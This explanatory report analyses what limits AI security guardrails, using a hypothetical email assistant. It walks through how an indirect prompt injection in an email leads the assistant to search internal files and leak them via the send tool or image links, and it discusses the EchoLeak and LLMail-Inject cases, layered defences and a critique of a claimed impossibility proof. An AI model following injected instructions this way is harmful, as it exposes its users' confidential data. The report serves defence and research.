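# What Most Limits AI Security Guardrails: Standards, Tooling, Evaluation, Organisations or the Technology Itself

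## What a security guardrail is and where it sits

A security guardrail is a control, inside or around an AI model, meant to keep a deployed system within a security policy when someone tries to make it break that policy. The policy might forbid the system from giving confidential files to outsiders, running a stranger's code, or telling a user how to build a weapon. Guardrails include text filters, permissions, approval buttons, logs, and behaviours that developers train into the model. Large software companies now build several into a single AI product, but attackers still get past them, and the people who build them disagree about what prevents better ones.

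The disagreement is easier to follow with an example, such as an email assistant that a company gives its staff. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's internal files and can send messages on an employee's behalf. Microsoft (with Copilot) and Google (with Gemini) sell assistants of roughly this kind, and both have published accounts of how they defend them.

### Language models, agents and two kinds of attack

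The assistant's core is a language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describing the model as "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". A token is a short piece of text, about four characters on average. The developer steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that comes before the user's request.

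A model by itself only produces text. When other software acts on that text, the model becomes part of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take steps on its own. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the agent's loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The software prompts the model, reads the output, calls whatever function the output specifies, and puts the result into the next prompt. The email assistant has three such functions, or tools: read mail, search files, and send a message.

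A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce output that its policy forbids, so the attacker is the employee using the model. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. In direct injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, the attacker types this text in. Indirect injection places it in content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. In that case the employee has done nothing wrong and, as NIST observes, is often the victim. Indirect injection is possible because the model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the attacker's email as one run of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data.

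### The path of one email

Suppose an outsider sends an employee a message that looks like business correspondence but also contains text aimed at the assistant. The text has no effect until the employee asks the assistant to summarise recent mail about a project. The software then retrieves the relevant messages, including the outsider's, and puts them in the prompt. If the injection works, the model's next output is a request to search the internal files for something confidential. The software runs the search with the employee's access rights, because it is acting for the employee, and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then outputs either a request to send that information to the outsider or an answer containing a link or image through which the employee's browser sends it out. The summary the employee sees may look normal.

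Each step has to succeed, and many attempts fail at one of them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated assistant much like this one. An entry counted only if the software retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the model called the send tool with the right contents. At the hardest level, those contents were a profit forecast from a different email. The 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 triggered the tool, and about 3,000 did so without any deployed defence catching them. That proportion is weak evidence of the odds a real company faces, since contestants could fail as often as they liked and the total includes all their failures.

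*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses the same weakness in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where one email from outside could expose internal data. The victim didn't have to click anything, only use Copilot as usual. Copilot already had a classifier to detect injections, a filter that removed certain links from answers, and browser rules against loading content from unapproved domains.

### Guardrails along the path

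In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) counts policies, technical controls and monitoring as guardrails. His six groups map onto the email's path as follows.

| Group in Vassilev | His examples | Where it would act on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Removal of personal data, detection of adversarial prompts, limits on the domain of inputs | Before the model reads the message |
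| Policy and governance | Limits on scope, regulatory constraints, role-based access rights | When the company settles what the assistant may open |
| Model-level | Alignment tuning, safety classifiers, confidence thresholds | While the model processes the message |
| Output | Redaction, hallucination detection, refusal templates | Before the answer reaches the employee |
| Action and execution | Safety interlocks, approval workflows, policy engines | Between the model's request for a tool and the tool's running |
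| Monitoring, auditing and logging | Drift detection, anomaly detection, audit trails | During the attack and after it |

Vassilev also sorts guardrails by the part of the system they sit in: the training data, the model, the application around it, or the cloud and network underneath. A company that buys an assistant usually controls only some of these parts.

Developers can add the earliest guardrail during **training**, by teaching a model to rank the instructions of its developer and user above any other text it reads. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) reports that training on adversarial examples made the Gemini 2.5 models significantly more resistant to prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that such training has since lowered the success rate of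 attacks, but gives no figure.

**Checks on input** can start in the mail system, before a message reaches the assistant. Microsoft (2026) announced that from early July, for customers on certain plans, its Defender product would by default quarantine messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injections. Another check can run when the assistant retrieves the message. Google runs emails and files through classifiers, which are models that sort text into malicious and harmless. It then blocks the answer, drops the offending item or lets everything through. Microsoft (2025) adds Spotlighting, which marks or transforms outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the employee's request.

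**Access rights** determine what a hijacked assistant could find. Microsoft notes that injection attacks rely on the assistant having the same permissions as its user, and it lets companies label sensitive files to control which data Copilot uses. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a blunter setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external email when it answers. This keeps an outsider's message from reaching the model, but it also excludes email from clients.

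**Limits on tool calls** apply after the model outputs a tool call and before the software runs it. According to Gavish, a central policy engine at Google controls which tools the assistant may call and in what combinations. Staff can change its configuration faster than they can retrain a model, which matters when a new attack appears.

**Checks on output** cover what the model writes. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and does not display images from external addresses. Google says this means the EchoLeak attack route does not apply to Gemini. Microsoft blocked a similar attack route through images in its own products after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it.

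**Human approval** requires a person to approve a consequential action before it happens. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the employee has to approve the text and send it. Gemini may ask for confirmation before it deletes calendar events. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the user experience somewhat worse but calls it very effective. In the running example, it would stop the outgoing message if the employee reads the draft, but it would not prevent a leak through an image in the answer.

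**Logging** rarely prevents the first leak, but it lets the company learn of the attack and fix the vulnerability. NIST adds that a provider can ban or otherwise act against users who deliberately attack its system. A ban doesn't work against an outsider who attacks by email, because they have no account.

Two families of guardrail appear across these layers. A detection guardrail, such as a classifier, labels text or behaviour as acceptable or not. An action-limiting guardrail restricts what the system can read, send or change, whatever the model has taken from the email. System prompts and training fit neither family, since they only shift what the model is likely to write. Microsoft makes a related distinction between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The guarantee covers only that attack.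 For example, a ban on external images closes that route however the email is worded, but leaves the send tool as open as before. Microsoft still relies on deterministic measures for the worst cases, because it designs its assistants assuming that some injections will succeed.

### Moderation and accuracy checks

Many products called guardrails serve purposes other than security. Content moderation keeps offensive or unlawful material away from an audience. A moderation filter might catch the assistant rewriting a colleague's message as an insult, but the insult would not put anyone's files at risk. Accuracy checks look for claims that the sources do not support. Vassilev's output group includes one such check, hallucination detection, which would flag a summary with the wrong delivery date.

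A filter against dangerous instructions is a moderation tool when users reach the topic by accident, but it becomes a security guardrail when a user tries to defeat it. Accuracy can also become a security matter when an attacker causes the errors. NIST, for example, lists indirect injections that make a model produce false summaries or suppress particular sources. Suppose a check misses one bad summary in a hundred. If the model's mistakes are accidental, the check catches the other ninety-nine, which may be good enough for the company. But an attacker who finds the kind of summary it misses will produce that kind every time. Results from moderation or accuracy tests therefore do not carry over to security, even for the same filter.

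### Three hard cases

A system prompt that tells the assistant "never reveal salaries" is a security guardrail by the definition above if its author wrote it to keep pay data from people who try to get it. It is a weak one because it only adds an instruction to the text the model reads, which may also contain an outsider's instructions. Microsoft classes system prompts as a probabilistic measure that has been shown to reduce the likelihood of injection, so the instruction is worth including, but it is a poor substitute for restricting access to the salary file.

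A file permission, by contrast, contains no AI and long predates language models. It still counts as a guardrail when it limits what the assistant can do under attack, which depends on whose permission it is. If the employee works in payroll and the assistant inherits the right to open the salary file, the outsider gets the salaries even though the permission works as designed. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using it for them. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* proposes viewing language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A permission does limit the damage if it gives the assistant less access than the employee has, for example by letting it summarise mail but not open payroll records. This is the rule of least privilege, under which a component gets only the access its task needs.

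The third case is a refusal learned in training, which involves no separate component. Some researchers would not count it as a guardrail. *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), reserves the word for external mechanisms that monitor and control a model without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Vassilev includes alignment tuning. The wider usage suits this report better, because a trained refusal can hold or fail under attack just as a filter can. NIST describes attackers who can modify a model's weights and remove its refusals by further training, a weakness that a filter on the provider's own servers does not share. In the email example, a refusal may not come into play, because the employee's request for a summary is harmless. The trained behaviour that matters there is ignoring commands inside a message.

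How broadly "guardrail" is defined affects the dispute over what limits guardrails most. If the term is used narrowly, guardrails are mostly filters, and their failures suggest limits in detection or in the model. If the term also covers file permissions, a company that gave its assistant access to everything has failed to apply an available guardrail.

### What "robust" means

A guardrail is robust if it holds against an adaptive attacker while the system remains useful. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed their contest for such attackers. They disclosed how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt and the exact names of the tools. They did not penalise failure, and they reported which obstacles each email had cleared, which is more detailed feedback than an outsider writing to a real company would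 usually get. After the first phase, they strengthened the defences, blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, and invited participants to try again.

Wang and colleagues put the attacker's problem formally. Let *P* be a prompt, *R* the model's response, and JUDGE a test that returns "true" when *R* achieves the attacker's harmful objective. Against a guardrail that inspects prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only if

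Assess(*P*) = allow **and** JUDGE(*R*) = true,

so the guardrail has passed the prompt and the model has still produced the harmful response. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a given test, which makes it an average over the attempts that the testers included. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' formulation searches all possible prompts for the one most likely to succeed. A filter can stop 99 of the 100 attacks in a test and fail almost every time against the hundredth, and an adaptive attacker will use the hundredth.

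Utility is how much of its legitimate work a system still does with the guardrail in place. The definition needs utility as well as robustness, because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would not summarise any mail. For a detection guardrail, part of the lost utility shows up in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to keep this rate below 5 per cent on test data, but in a company that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, a rate of 5 per cent would mean 500 wrongly flagged messages daily. Action-limiting guardrails can also reduce utility without raising false alarms. An assistant with no send tool, for example, cannot send the reply that the employee wanted.

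Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and security as its ability to withstand attacks that would force it out of that state. NIST recommends measuring such properties together for every new defence, because a defence that improves security but reduces accuracy is not clearly better than the one it replaces. Wang and colleagues add delay and the computing power required to the comparison. An accurate filter may go unused if it takes ten seconds per email.

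### Five candidate answers

There are five main explanations for why guardrails are not more robust. The first is that builders and buyers lack enough agreed standards for requirements, interfaces and testing, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* notes that the NCSC's advice already follows a baseline from the European standards body ETSI. The second is that the tooling is immature. Wang and colleagues describe a fragmented collection of products, many of which do not adapt well to other models, attack types or settings. The third is that evaluations are misleading, since NIST finds that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries unforeseen attacks on them. The fourth is that organisations do not apply controls they already know about. TechTarget's *How to build AI security guardrails without blocking innovation* cites an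 IBM report in which 97 per cent of the organisations that had suffered breaches of AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. The fifth is the technology itself, which in the NCSC's view inherently does not distinguish instructions from data, so products added around a model may never remove the weakness completely.

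## How to tell whether something is the bottleneck

All five explanations can be true at once, and people who accept them all can still disagree about what to fix first. A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the factor whose improvement would reduce harm most for a given cost if the others stayed the same. Finding it requires comparing possible improvements, because the size of a problem is a poor guide to which improvement to choose.

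Development economists have studied a similar problem. A poor country may have bad roads, weak schools, expensive credit and corrupt courts, and its government cannot fix them all at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that governments first address the constraint whose removal would raise growth most. The World Bank and other donors adopted the method. Applying it to AI security guardrails is this report's own extension, and some parts fit better than others.

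### Why the biggest problem may not be the bottleneck

Hausmann and colleagues begin with an economy that has several distortions, τ₁ to τₖ. Each is a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out, such as the gap a tax creates. If *u* is the welfare of the average person, a small change in distortion *j* has this effect:

d*u*/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(gapᵢ)/∂τⱼ

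Here gapᵢ is the difference between the social and private value of activity *i*, and λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion *j* a little. The sum is the total of the side effects on every other distorted activity, which can add to the gain or cancel it. For example, cutting the tariff on a component makes the finished product more profitable to build. If a second tariff already causes too much of the finished product to be made, the cut makes that excess worse. Oxford Policy Management's *Why do we need diagnostics?* gives the general result that where there are several distortions, removing one does not necessarily improve welfare.

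Since nobody can predict most of these side effects, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to target the largest λ, where the side effects are least likely to cancel out the direct gain. The largest λ may not go with the largest τ. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing by abolishing the tax, because its firms have no investments worth borrowing for. Similarly, a company may have a very poor injection filter, but a better one will prevent little harm if the company's email assistant cannot open confidential files or send anything out.

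### Shortages, complaints and single incidents

A real shortage is easy to mistake for a bottleneck. Workers in both Brazil and El Salvador had few years of schooling by Latin American standards, but Hausmann and colleagues found that the financial return to education was about the highest in the region in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. More graduates might have helped Brazil grow, while in El Salvador they would mainly have lowered graduates' pay. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that low demand for skills can itself cause low schooling, since people have less reason to study for jobs that do not exist. Low demand could also cause a shortage of guardrail standards. If few buyers ask for conformity to a standard, publishing more standards will not change much. The IBM figure on missing access controls is also,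 taken alone, only evidence of a shortage, because it doesn't show how many of those breaches the controls would have stopped.

Complaints are also a poor guide to the bottleneck. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) reviewed 55 growth studies covering 48 countries. Electricity came up in 96 per cent of the studies, but only 40 per cent identified it as a binding constraint, and many identified several constraints. Tanzania's economy had been growing by more than 7 per cent a year even though only 24 per cent of its people had electricity.

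It also matters which firms report the problem. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn reports Rodrik's worry that asking successful firms about their problems may mislead, presumably because those firms have found ways to cope. Hahn is not convinced, because a firm that handles complicated labour law well may still name it as the main constraint on its growth. He suggests separating the constraints on existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing. The same distinction applies to AI agents, since a survey of companies that run them misses companies that gave up on an agent because they could not make it safe.

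Finding the cause of one incident does not identify the bottleneck. In the email example, a better filter, a more resistant model or tighter access rights would each have prevented the leak, so an investigator could correctly blame any of the three. Ranking them depends on how many other attacks each change would have stopped and at what cost. A collection of incidents can help with that if it also covers failed attacks.

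### Four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, systematised how analysts should carry out a diagnosis. Santos and Hani take four tests from their work:

1. The scarce factor has a high price.
2. When its supply changes, the outcome changes.
3. People go to some trouble to work around the shortage.
4. Those who need the factor least do best.

**Price** works best as a test where there is a free market. Many African governments set electricity tariffs below the cost of generation, so power is both cheap and scarce. In such cases, economists estimate a shadow price, which is what people would give up to have more. McCulloch and Zileviciute infer one from the cost of running private generators, which in Uganda is two to six times the cost of grid power.

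For guardrails too, the usefulness that companies give up is a better signal than price, because vendors bundle filters with their models and buyers often cannot judge the quality of what they pay for. Companies give up usefulness when, for example, they require human approval or keep external email away from Copilot. If many companies make sacrifices of this size, they evidently lack a cheap and reliable way to keep hostile text from doing damage. This does not show whether better tools could provide one or whether the model's limitations make one impossible.

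**Changes in supply** give more direct evidence. When El Salvador received a large increase in remittances, money sent home by workers abroad, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment hardly moved. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was not holding the country back. A corollary from the economist Lant Pritchett is that if a constraint binds, even a modest reform should have a noticeable effect (cited in *Beyond the Financial Crisis*, Lejarraga's 2009 survey of growth diagnoses in Africa).

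Microsoft's plan to quarantine suspected injections by default could help test whether poor adoption is the bottleneck, because it extends a control to customers who did nothing to get it. If adoption is the bottleneck, successful attacks on those customers should fall noticeably. If companies adopted a new standard and their breach rate did not change, that would be evidence against the standards explanation. Both tests need a comparison with similar companies that did not get the change, because attacks rise and fall for other reasons.

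**Workarounds** can point to a bottleneck, often before any outcome data exist. About 60 per cent of businesses in Nigeria, where grid power is unreliable, own a generator. In AI security, large buyers who write their own test suites and supplier questionnaires may be working around missing standards, and firms that build filters in-house may be working around immature products. Microsoft plans for prompt injections that succeed, which looks like a workaround for a weakness in the model itself.

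This test can rarely show that the organisation itself is the bottleneck, because organisations only spend money to get around constraints they have noticed. A company that neglects known controls does not build a workaround for its own neglect, so an absence of workarounds could mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody has looked.

**Who does best** is the test that Hausmann explains with animals in the Sahara, in a passage that Hahn quotes. Camels are common there and hippopotamuses are rare. Since camels need little water and hippopotamuses need a great deal, water is probably what limits animal life. The test is attractive for guardrails because the rival explanations predict different camels:

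- If the weakness of the model is the bottleneck, assistants that read only trusted text, or cannot act on what they read, should suffer much less harm than those that read anything and act freely.
- If organisations are the bottleneck, products that arrive with safe settings should do better than equally capable products that each customer has to configure.
- If standards are the bottleneck, systems from a single supplier should do better than systems assembled from several suppliers' parts.

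"Doing better" has to mean less harm for a similar amount and kind of use, because an assistant that handles nothing valuable will have no record of harm, whatever its guardrails.

Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against applying the method indiscriminately, and McCulloch and Zileviciute report their doubts about how well analysts can read the signals. A post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog objects that the method seldom produces priorities, because almost every issue turns out to be a major constraint in some context. That objection is fair when an analyst tests only one favoured constraint. Santos and Hani say the verdict must be relative, so a lack of skills is the binding constraint only if skills are scarcer than the things that have to go with them. Even if standards are bad, an analyst who never examines tools or permissions therefore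 hasn't shown that standards are the bottleneck.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the answer can depend on circumstances. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on AI systems in a year. A share *c* of the attempts meets systems with guardrails, where a proportion *b* gets through, and *b* starts at 5 per cent. Elsewhere 50 per cent get through. In both groups, 40 per cent of the attacks that get through do harm. The number of harmful attacks is then

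*H* = 1,000 × [*c* × *b* × 0.4 + (1 − *c*) × 0.5 × 0.4].

| Share meeting guardrails (*c*) | Bypass rate (*b*) | Harmful attacks, with guardrails | Harmful attacks, without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 6 | 140 | 146 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 3 | 140 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At *c* = 0.3, a research breakthrough that halves the bypass rate prevents three of the 146 harmful attacks. Even a perfect guardrail would prevent only six, because the other 140 happen where there is no guardrail. Doubling *c* to 0.6 prevents 54. Once every attack meets a guardrail, adoption can't increase any further, and halving the bypass rate removes half of the remaining harm. The bottleneck has then moved from adoption to quality, even though the guardrails are no worse than before.

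If *c* is the share of attacks that meet a guardrail, halving the bypass rate prevents 10*c* harmful attacks, and halving the unprotected share prevents 90(1 − *c*). These are equal at *c* = 0.9, so on these numbers adoption is the better target until 90% of attacks meet a guardrail.

The bottleneck also moves in economies. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, then fell into a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues interpret this as growth making other weaknesses, such as poor institutions, more damaging until one of them could become the new constraint. *Diagnostics Before Prescription* (Rodrik, 2010) describes successful countries as those that keep repeating the diagnosis. An answer about guardrails should likewise specify a date, and probably a sector, since a large bank and a dental practice may have very different values of *c*.

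Adoption and quality are not among the five explanations. Hausmann and colleagues handle this with a decision tree, first finding which broad determinant of growth is weak and then asking why. A low *c* could result from missing standards that leave buyers unsure what to install, products that are too hard to fit, or managers who never asked. A *b* that does not improve could result from misleading tests that reward the wrong designs, or from a model that permits nothing better. So even knowing *c* and *b* exactly would narrow the dispute without settling it.

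### Complements, displaced attacks and costs

The definition of a bottleneck holds the other factors fixed, which is a problem when factors are complements, meaning that improving one makes an improvement in the other worth more. In the example, raising *c* to 0.6 prevents 54 harmful attacks and halving *b* prevents three, but doing both prevents 60, three more than the sum of the separate gains. The effect is mild here, but if guardrails let through 50 per cent of attacks, the same share that would succeed without them, wider adoption would prevent none. Similarly, a test standard may be close to worthless if no product supports it, and so may a product if buyers cannot compare it with its rivals.

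Lejarraga reports the economist Avinash Dixit's objection that several constraints may interact, so that a country has to relax more than one at once. In the extreme case, where neither of two improvements has any effect without the other, a search for a single bottleneck would find no benefit from either, so it makes sense to assess them together.

With substitutes, by contrast, improving one makes the other less valuable. Detection guardrails and action-limiting guardrails are partly substitutes. At *c* = 1, halving the bypass rate prevents ten harmful attacks. If tighter permissions had already cut the share of successful attacks that do harm from 40 to 20 per cent, the same improvement in detection would prevent only five. Two experts can give opposite advice about filters because they are assuming different permissions.

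A more serious difficulty is that attackers choose their targets. In the example, *c* is the share of attacks that meet guardrails, which can differ from the share of systems that have them. Suppose 60 per cent of systems have guardrails, but half of the attackers who would have met them go to an unprotected system instead. Then *c* is only 0.3, and the total is 146 again. If every attacker could spot the unprotected systems and switch to them freely, the total would stay at 200 for as long as enough such systems remained, because adoption would only move the harm from adopters to everyone else.

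How far this happens depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same email to thousands of companies doesn't care which of them leaks, but someone who wants one company's merger plans has no other target and will work to beat its guardrail. Widespread use of one product could also raise the bypass rate, *b*, because a single bypass would then work against many companies. With full adoption and a bypass rate of 20 per cent, the example gives 80 harmful attacks instead of 20.

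Costs can reverse the order. At *c* = 0.3, doubling adoption prevents 18 times as many harmful attacks as halving the bypass rate, so it is the better investment only if it costs less than 18 times as much. It may cost more than that, because one developer can improve a model and deliver the result to every customer, while adoption may require thousands of companies to review their permissions one at a time. The comparison should also include lost utility, since a stricter filter's false alarms may cost a company more than the attacks do.

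### The answer depends on the goal

Economists had the same problem when they looked for constraints on growth. Lejarraga notes that a country may care more about poverty, equality or peace than about growth, and that a method built to find constraints on growth is ill suited to finding what limits progress on those goals. People who argue about guardrails have at least three different goals.

One goal is to stop every attack. This goal suits a system where a single failure would be a disaster, so the average bypass rate is the wrong measure of success. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success. Halving the bypass rate lowers that only to about 92 per cent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than either figure. Wider adoption of guardrails elsewhere does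 not protect this system. Its owner needs something close to a guarantee, so the technology is the first place to look for the bottleneck.

Another goal is to limit harm, accepting that some attacks will succeed. The share of successful attacks that do harm, 40 per cent in the example, then matters as much as the bypass rate. Suppose suppliers changed the default permissions in every system so that only 20 per cent of successful attacks did harm. The total at *c* = 0.3 would fall from 146 to 73, a bigger reduction than doubling adoption of the existing guardrails would bring. If only the companies that already had guardrails tightened their permissions, the total would fall only to 143, so nearly all the benefit depends on reaching the companies that have done nothing. This count treats all harmful attacks as equal, although one leaked payroll file can do more harm than dozens of leaked lunch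 invitations.

The third goal is to bring ordinary deployments up to known practice. Someone with this goal takes current guardrails as they are and asks why so many systems lack them. In the example, 20 of the 146 harmful attacks would remain if every company followed known practice, so the other 126 happen because companies don't follow it. The technology cannot be the bottleneck here, because the goal can be met without improving it, which leaves standards, tools and organisations as candidates. A regulator responsible for thousands of small firms might reasonably work on those 126 attacks, while the owner of one heavily attacked system that already has every known control faces only the kind of attack that makes up the other 20.

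## Whether theory rules out robust guardrails

An owner who has applied every known control to a heavily attacked system still wants to know whether anyone could build a guardrail that always holds. If nobody can, the technology itself limits this owner, and better standards or products will only bring the system closer to that limit. Some researchers argue that such a limit follows from how language models work, while others offer mathematical proofs, which vary considerably in how much they establish.

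### Why databases have a fix and language models do not

In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, made an argument based on the technology's design in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that engineers have known about for nearly 30 years.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a web shop looks up visitors' orders by surname, and a careless programmer writes code that pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change the command. The database receives a single string in which nothing marks which part came from the shop, and it executes all of it. An attacker can use an ordinary web form in this way to copy or alter a whole database.

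A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure without using the surname itself. The database can then treat the surname only as a value to look up. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because this procedure does not depend on recognising it.

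A language model has no separate slot for data, because it predicts the next token from everything in its prompt at once. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give outside text less weight. But the markers are also tokens in the prompt, and training only makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction.

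A change of design might not remove the difficulty that an email assistant has to interpret the emails it handles, whereas a database can store a surname without interpreting it. If a client writes that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, the employee may well want the assistant to change the calendar, in which case outside text should affect what the assistant does. Even a model with a separate input for data would need some way to determine how much influence the data should have.

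David C prefers to compare the model with a confused deputy, but the flaw is harder to fix in a model than in older software. Suppose a print service may write to every folder on a computer, and a user gets it to overwrite a file that the user has no right to change. Engineers can fix this by making the service use the permissions of whoever made the request, since each request can be traced to a user. When a language model outputs a request to send a file, the request results from a computation over the whole text, and no reliable record shows whether the employee's sentence or the outsider's caused it. He therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and thinks its owners can reduce the risk but not remove it.

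He advises developers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software. One proposal he cites would reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the proposal's author accepted that this would "massively limit" what agents can do.

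The argument gives good reason to doubt that a filter or further training will ever provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does. It is not a proof, and David C claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. The argument also gives no success rate for attacks. A model that learned to ignore outside instructions in all but one case in a billion would still have no boundary between instructions and data, but most companies would be content with it.

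### A theorem about every finite set of guardrails

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, claims to have a proof that rules out robust guardrails. IEEE Security & Privacy published his article in May 2026, and in June NIST announced that his result implies there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Help Net Security repeated the claim in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

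The proof builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev's preprint uses a version about the length of computer programs, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a million random coin tosses, because it would have to contain the results themselves. For any *n*, the statement "every program that prints the string *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many strings. Chaitin showed that any given proof checker can verify such statements only up to a certain *n*.

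Suppose the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some very large *n*. Someone could then write a program that goes through all strings and all possible proofs, stops at the first string with an accepted proof, and prints it. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is 20 bits when *n* is a million, plus a fixed amount for the checker and the search. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. It would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is impossible, so no such proof exists.

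Vassilev applies this to guardrails in four steps:

1. An organisation has a policy Π, which blocks a set of prompts, Γ. The guardrails are a checker *C*, and *C*(*T*, *p*) = 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify.
2. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
3. Let *T* be the statement that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits. For some prompt *x* in Γ, *T* is true but *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*.
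4. Therefore some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system.

The first three steps are essentially Chaitin's theorem applied to a set of prompts, but the fourth does not follow from them. The fact that the checker cannot verify concerns the shortest program that prints a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to judge whether the prompt breaks the policy. For example, a prompt might contain a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a million random letters. The checker may be unable to prove that the letters lack a short description, but a filter can still block the prompt because of its first line. The theorem is also about prompts that are already blocked, because *x* is in Γ, which Vassilev defines as the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

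The proof also relies on a mechanical way to tell which prompts belong to Γ, because its search program goes through every prompt in Γ up to a given length. A guardrail that used the same method could block every prompt in Γ.

A guardrail that refuses every prompt shows that Vassilev's conclusion needs a premise beyond the theorem. This guardrail is finite because it consists of one rule, and Γ is infinite because the guardrail blocks every possible prompt, so the theorem applies. There is some true statement about program length that the guardrail cannot verify, but no prompt gets past it, so Vassilev's conclusion is false in this case.

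A natural argument that theory rules out robust guardrails rests on two claims. The first is that, to be useful, a guardrail must let through all acceptable prompts, so it can't simply refuse everything. The second is that no mechanical procedure can separate acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones. If both were true, every guardrail that was useful in this sense would also let some unacceptable prompt through. The second claim would need a proof, but Vassilev's preprint supports it with examples. He points out that a question about how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. He also lists fictional framings, gradual escalation over a conversation, and extreme politeness.

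These are good reasons to expect guardrails to make mistakes, but they do not show that every guardrail must let an attack through. There may be infinitely many ways to phrase a request, but a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rule for recognising even numbers does. When a question is ambiguous, a guardrail can refuse it, though this makes the chatbot less useful. A bank could also limit its chatbot to 100 fixed questions that customers pick from a menu. The chatbot would still be of some use, and no clever wording would get past the guardrail because customers could not enter their own words.

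Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for each. Vassilev replies that there are not enough resources on Earth to go through them all. That is correct, but it is a practical limit and does not follow from Gödel's work. Under the theorem, there is a true statement that the checker cannot prove, but in one of the proof's two cases the statement *T* is false. Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to prove *T* in that case as satisfying the theorem.

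The argument also works only if the shortest program that outputs the prompt is longer than the checker, because the search program in the proof contains the checker. A prompt of a million tokens is about four million characters, or 32 million bits at eight bits per character, while a classifier with a billion parameters takes up billions of bits. Unless that classifier can be described in far fewer bits than it takes to store, no prompt of that length is complex enough for the argument to apply.

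These objections concern the proof in the April 2026 preprint. The abstract of the published Vassilev article still includes the claim of "information-theoretic limitations" but omits the preprint abstract's references to Gödel and practical remedies. Nobody seems to have published a criticism of the proof or a reply to it so far.

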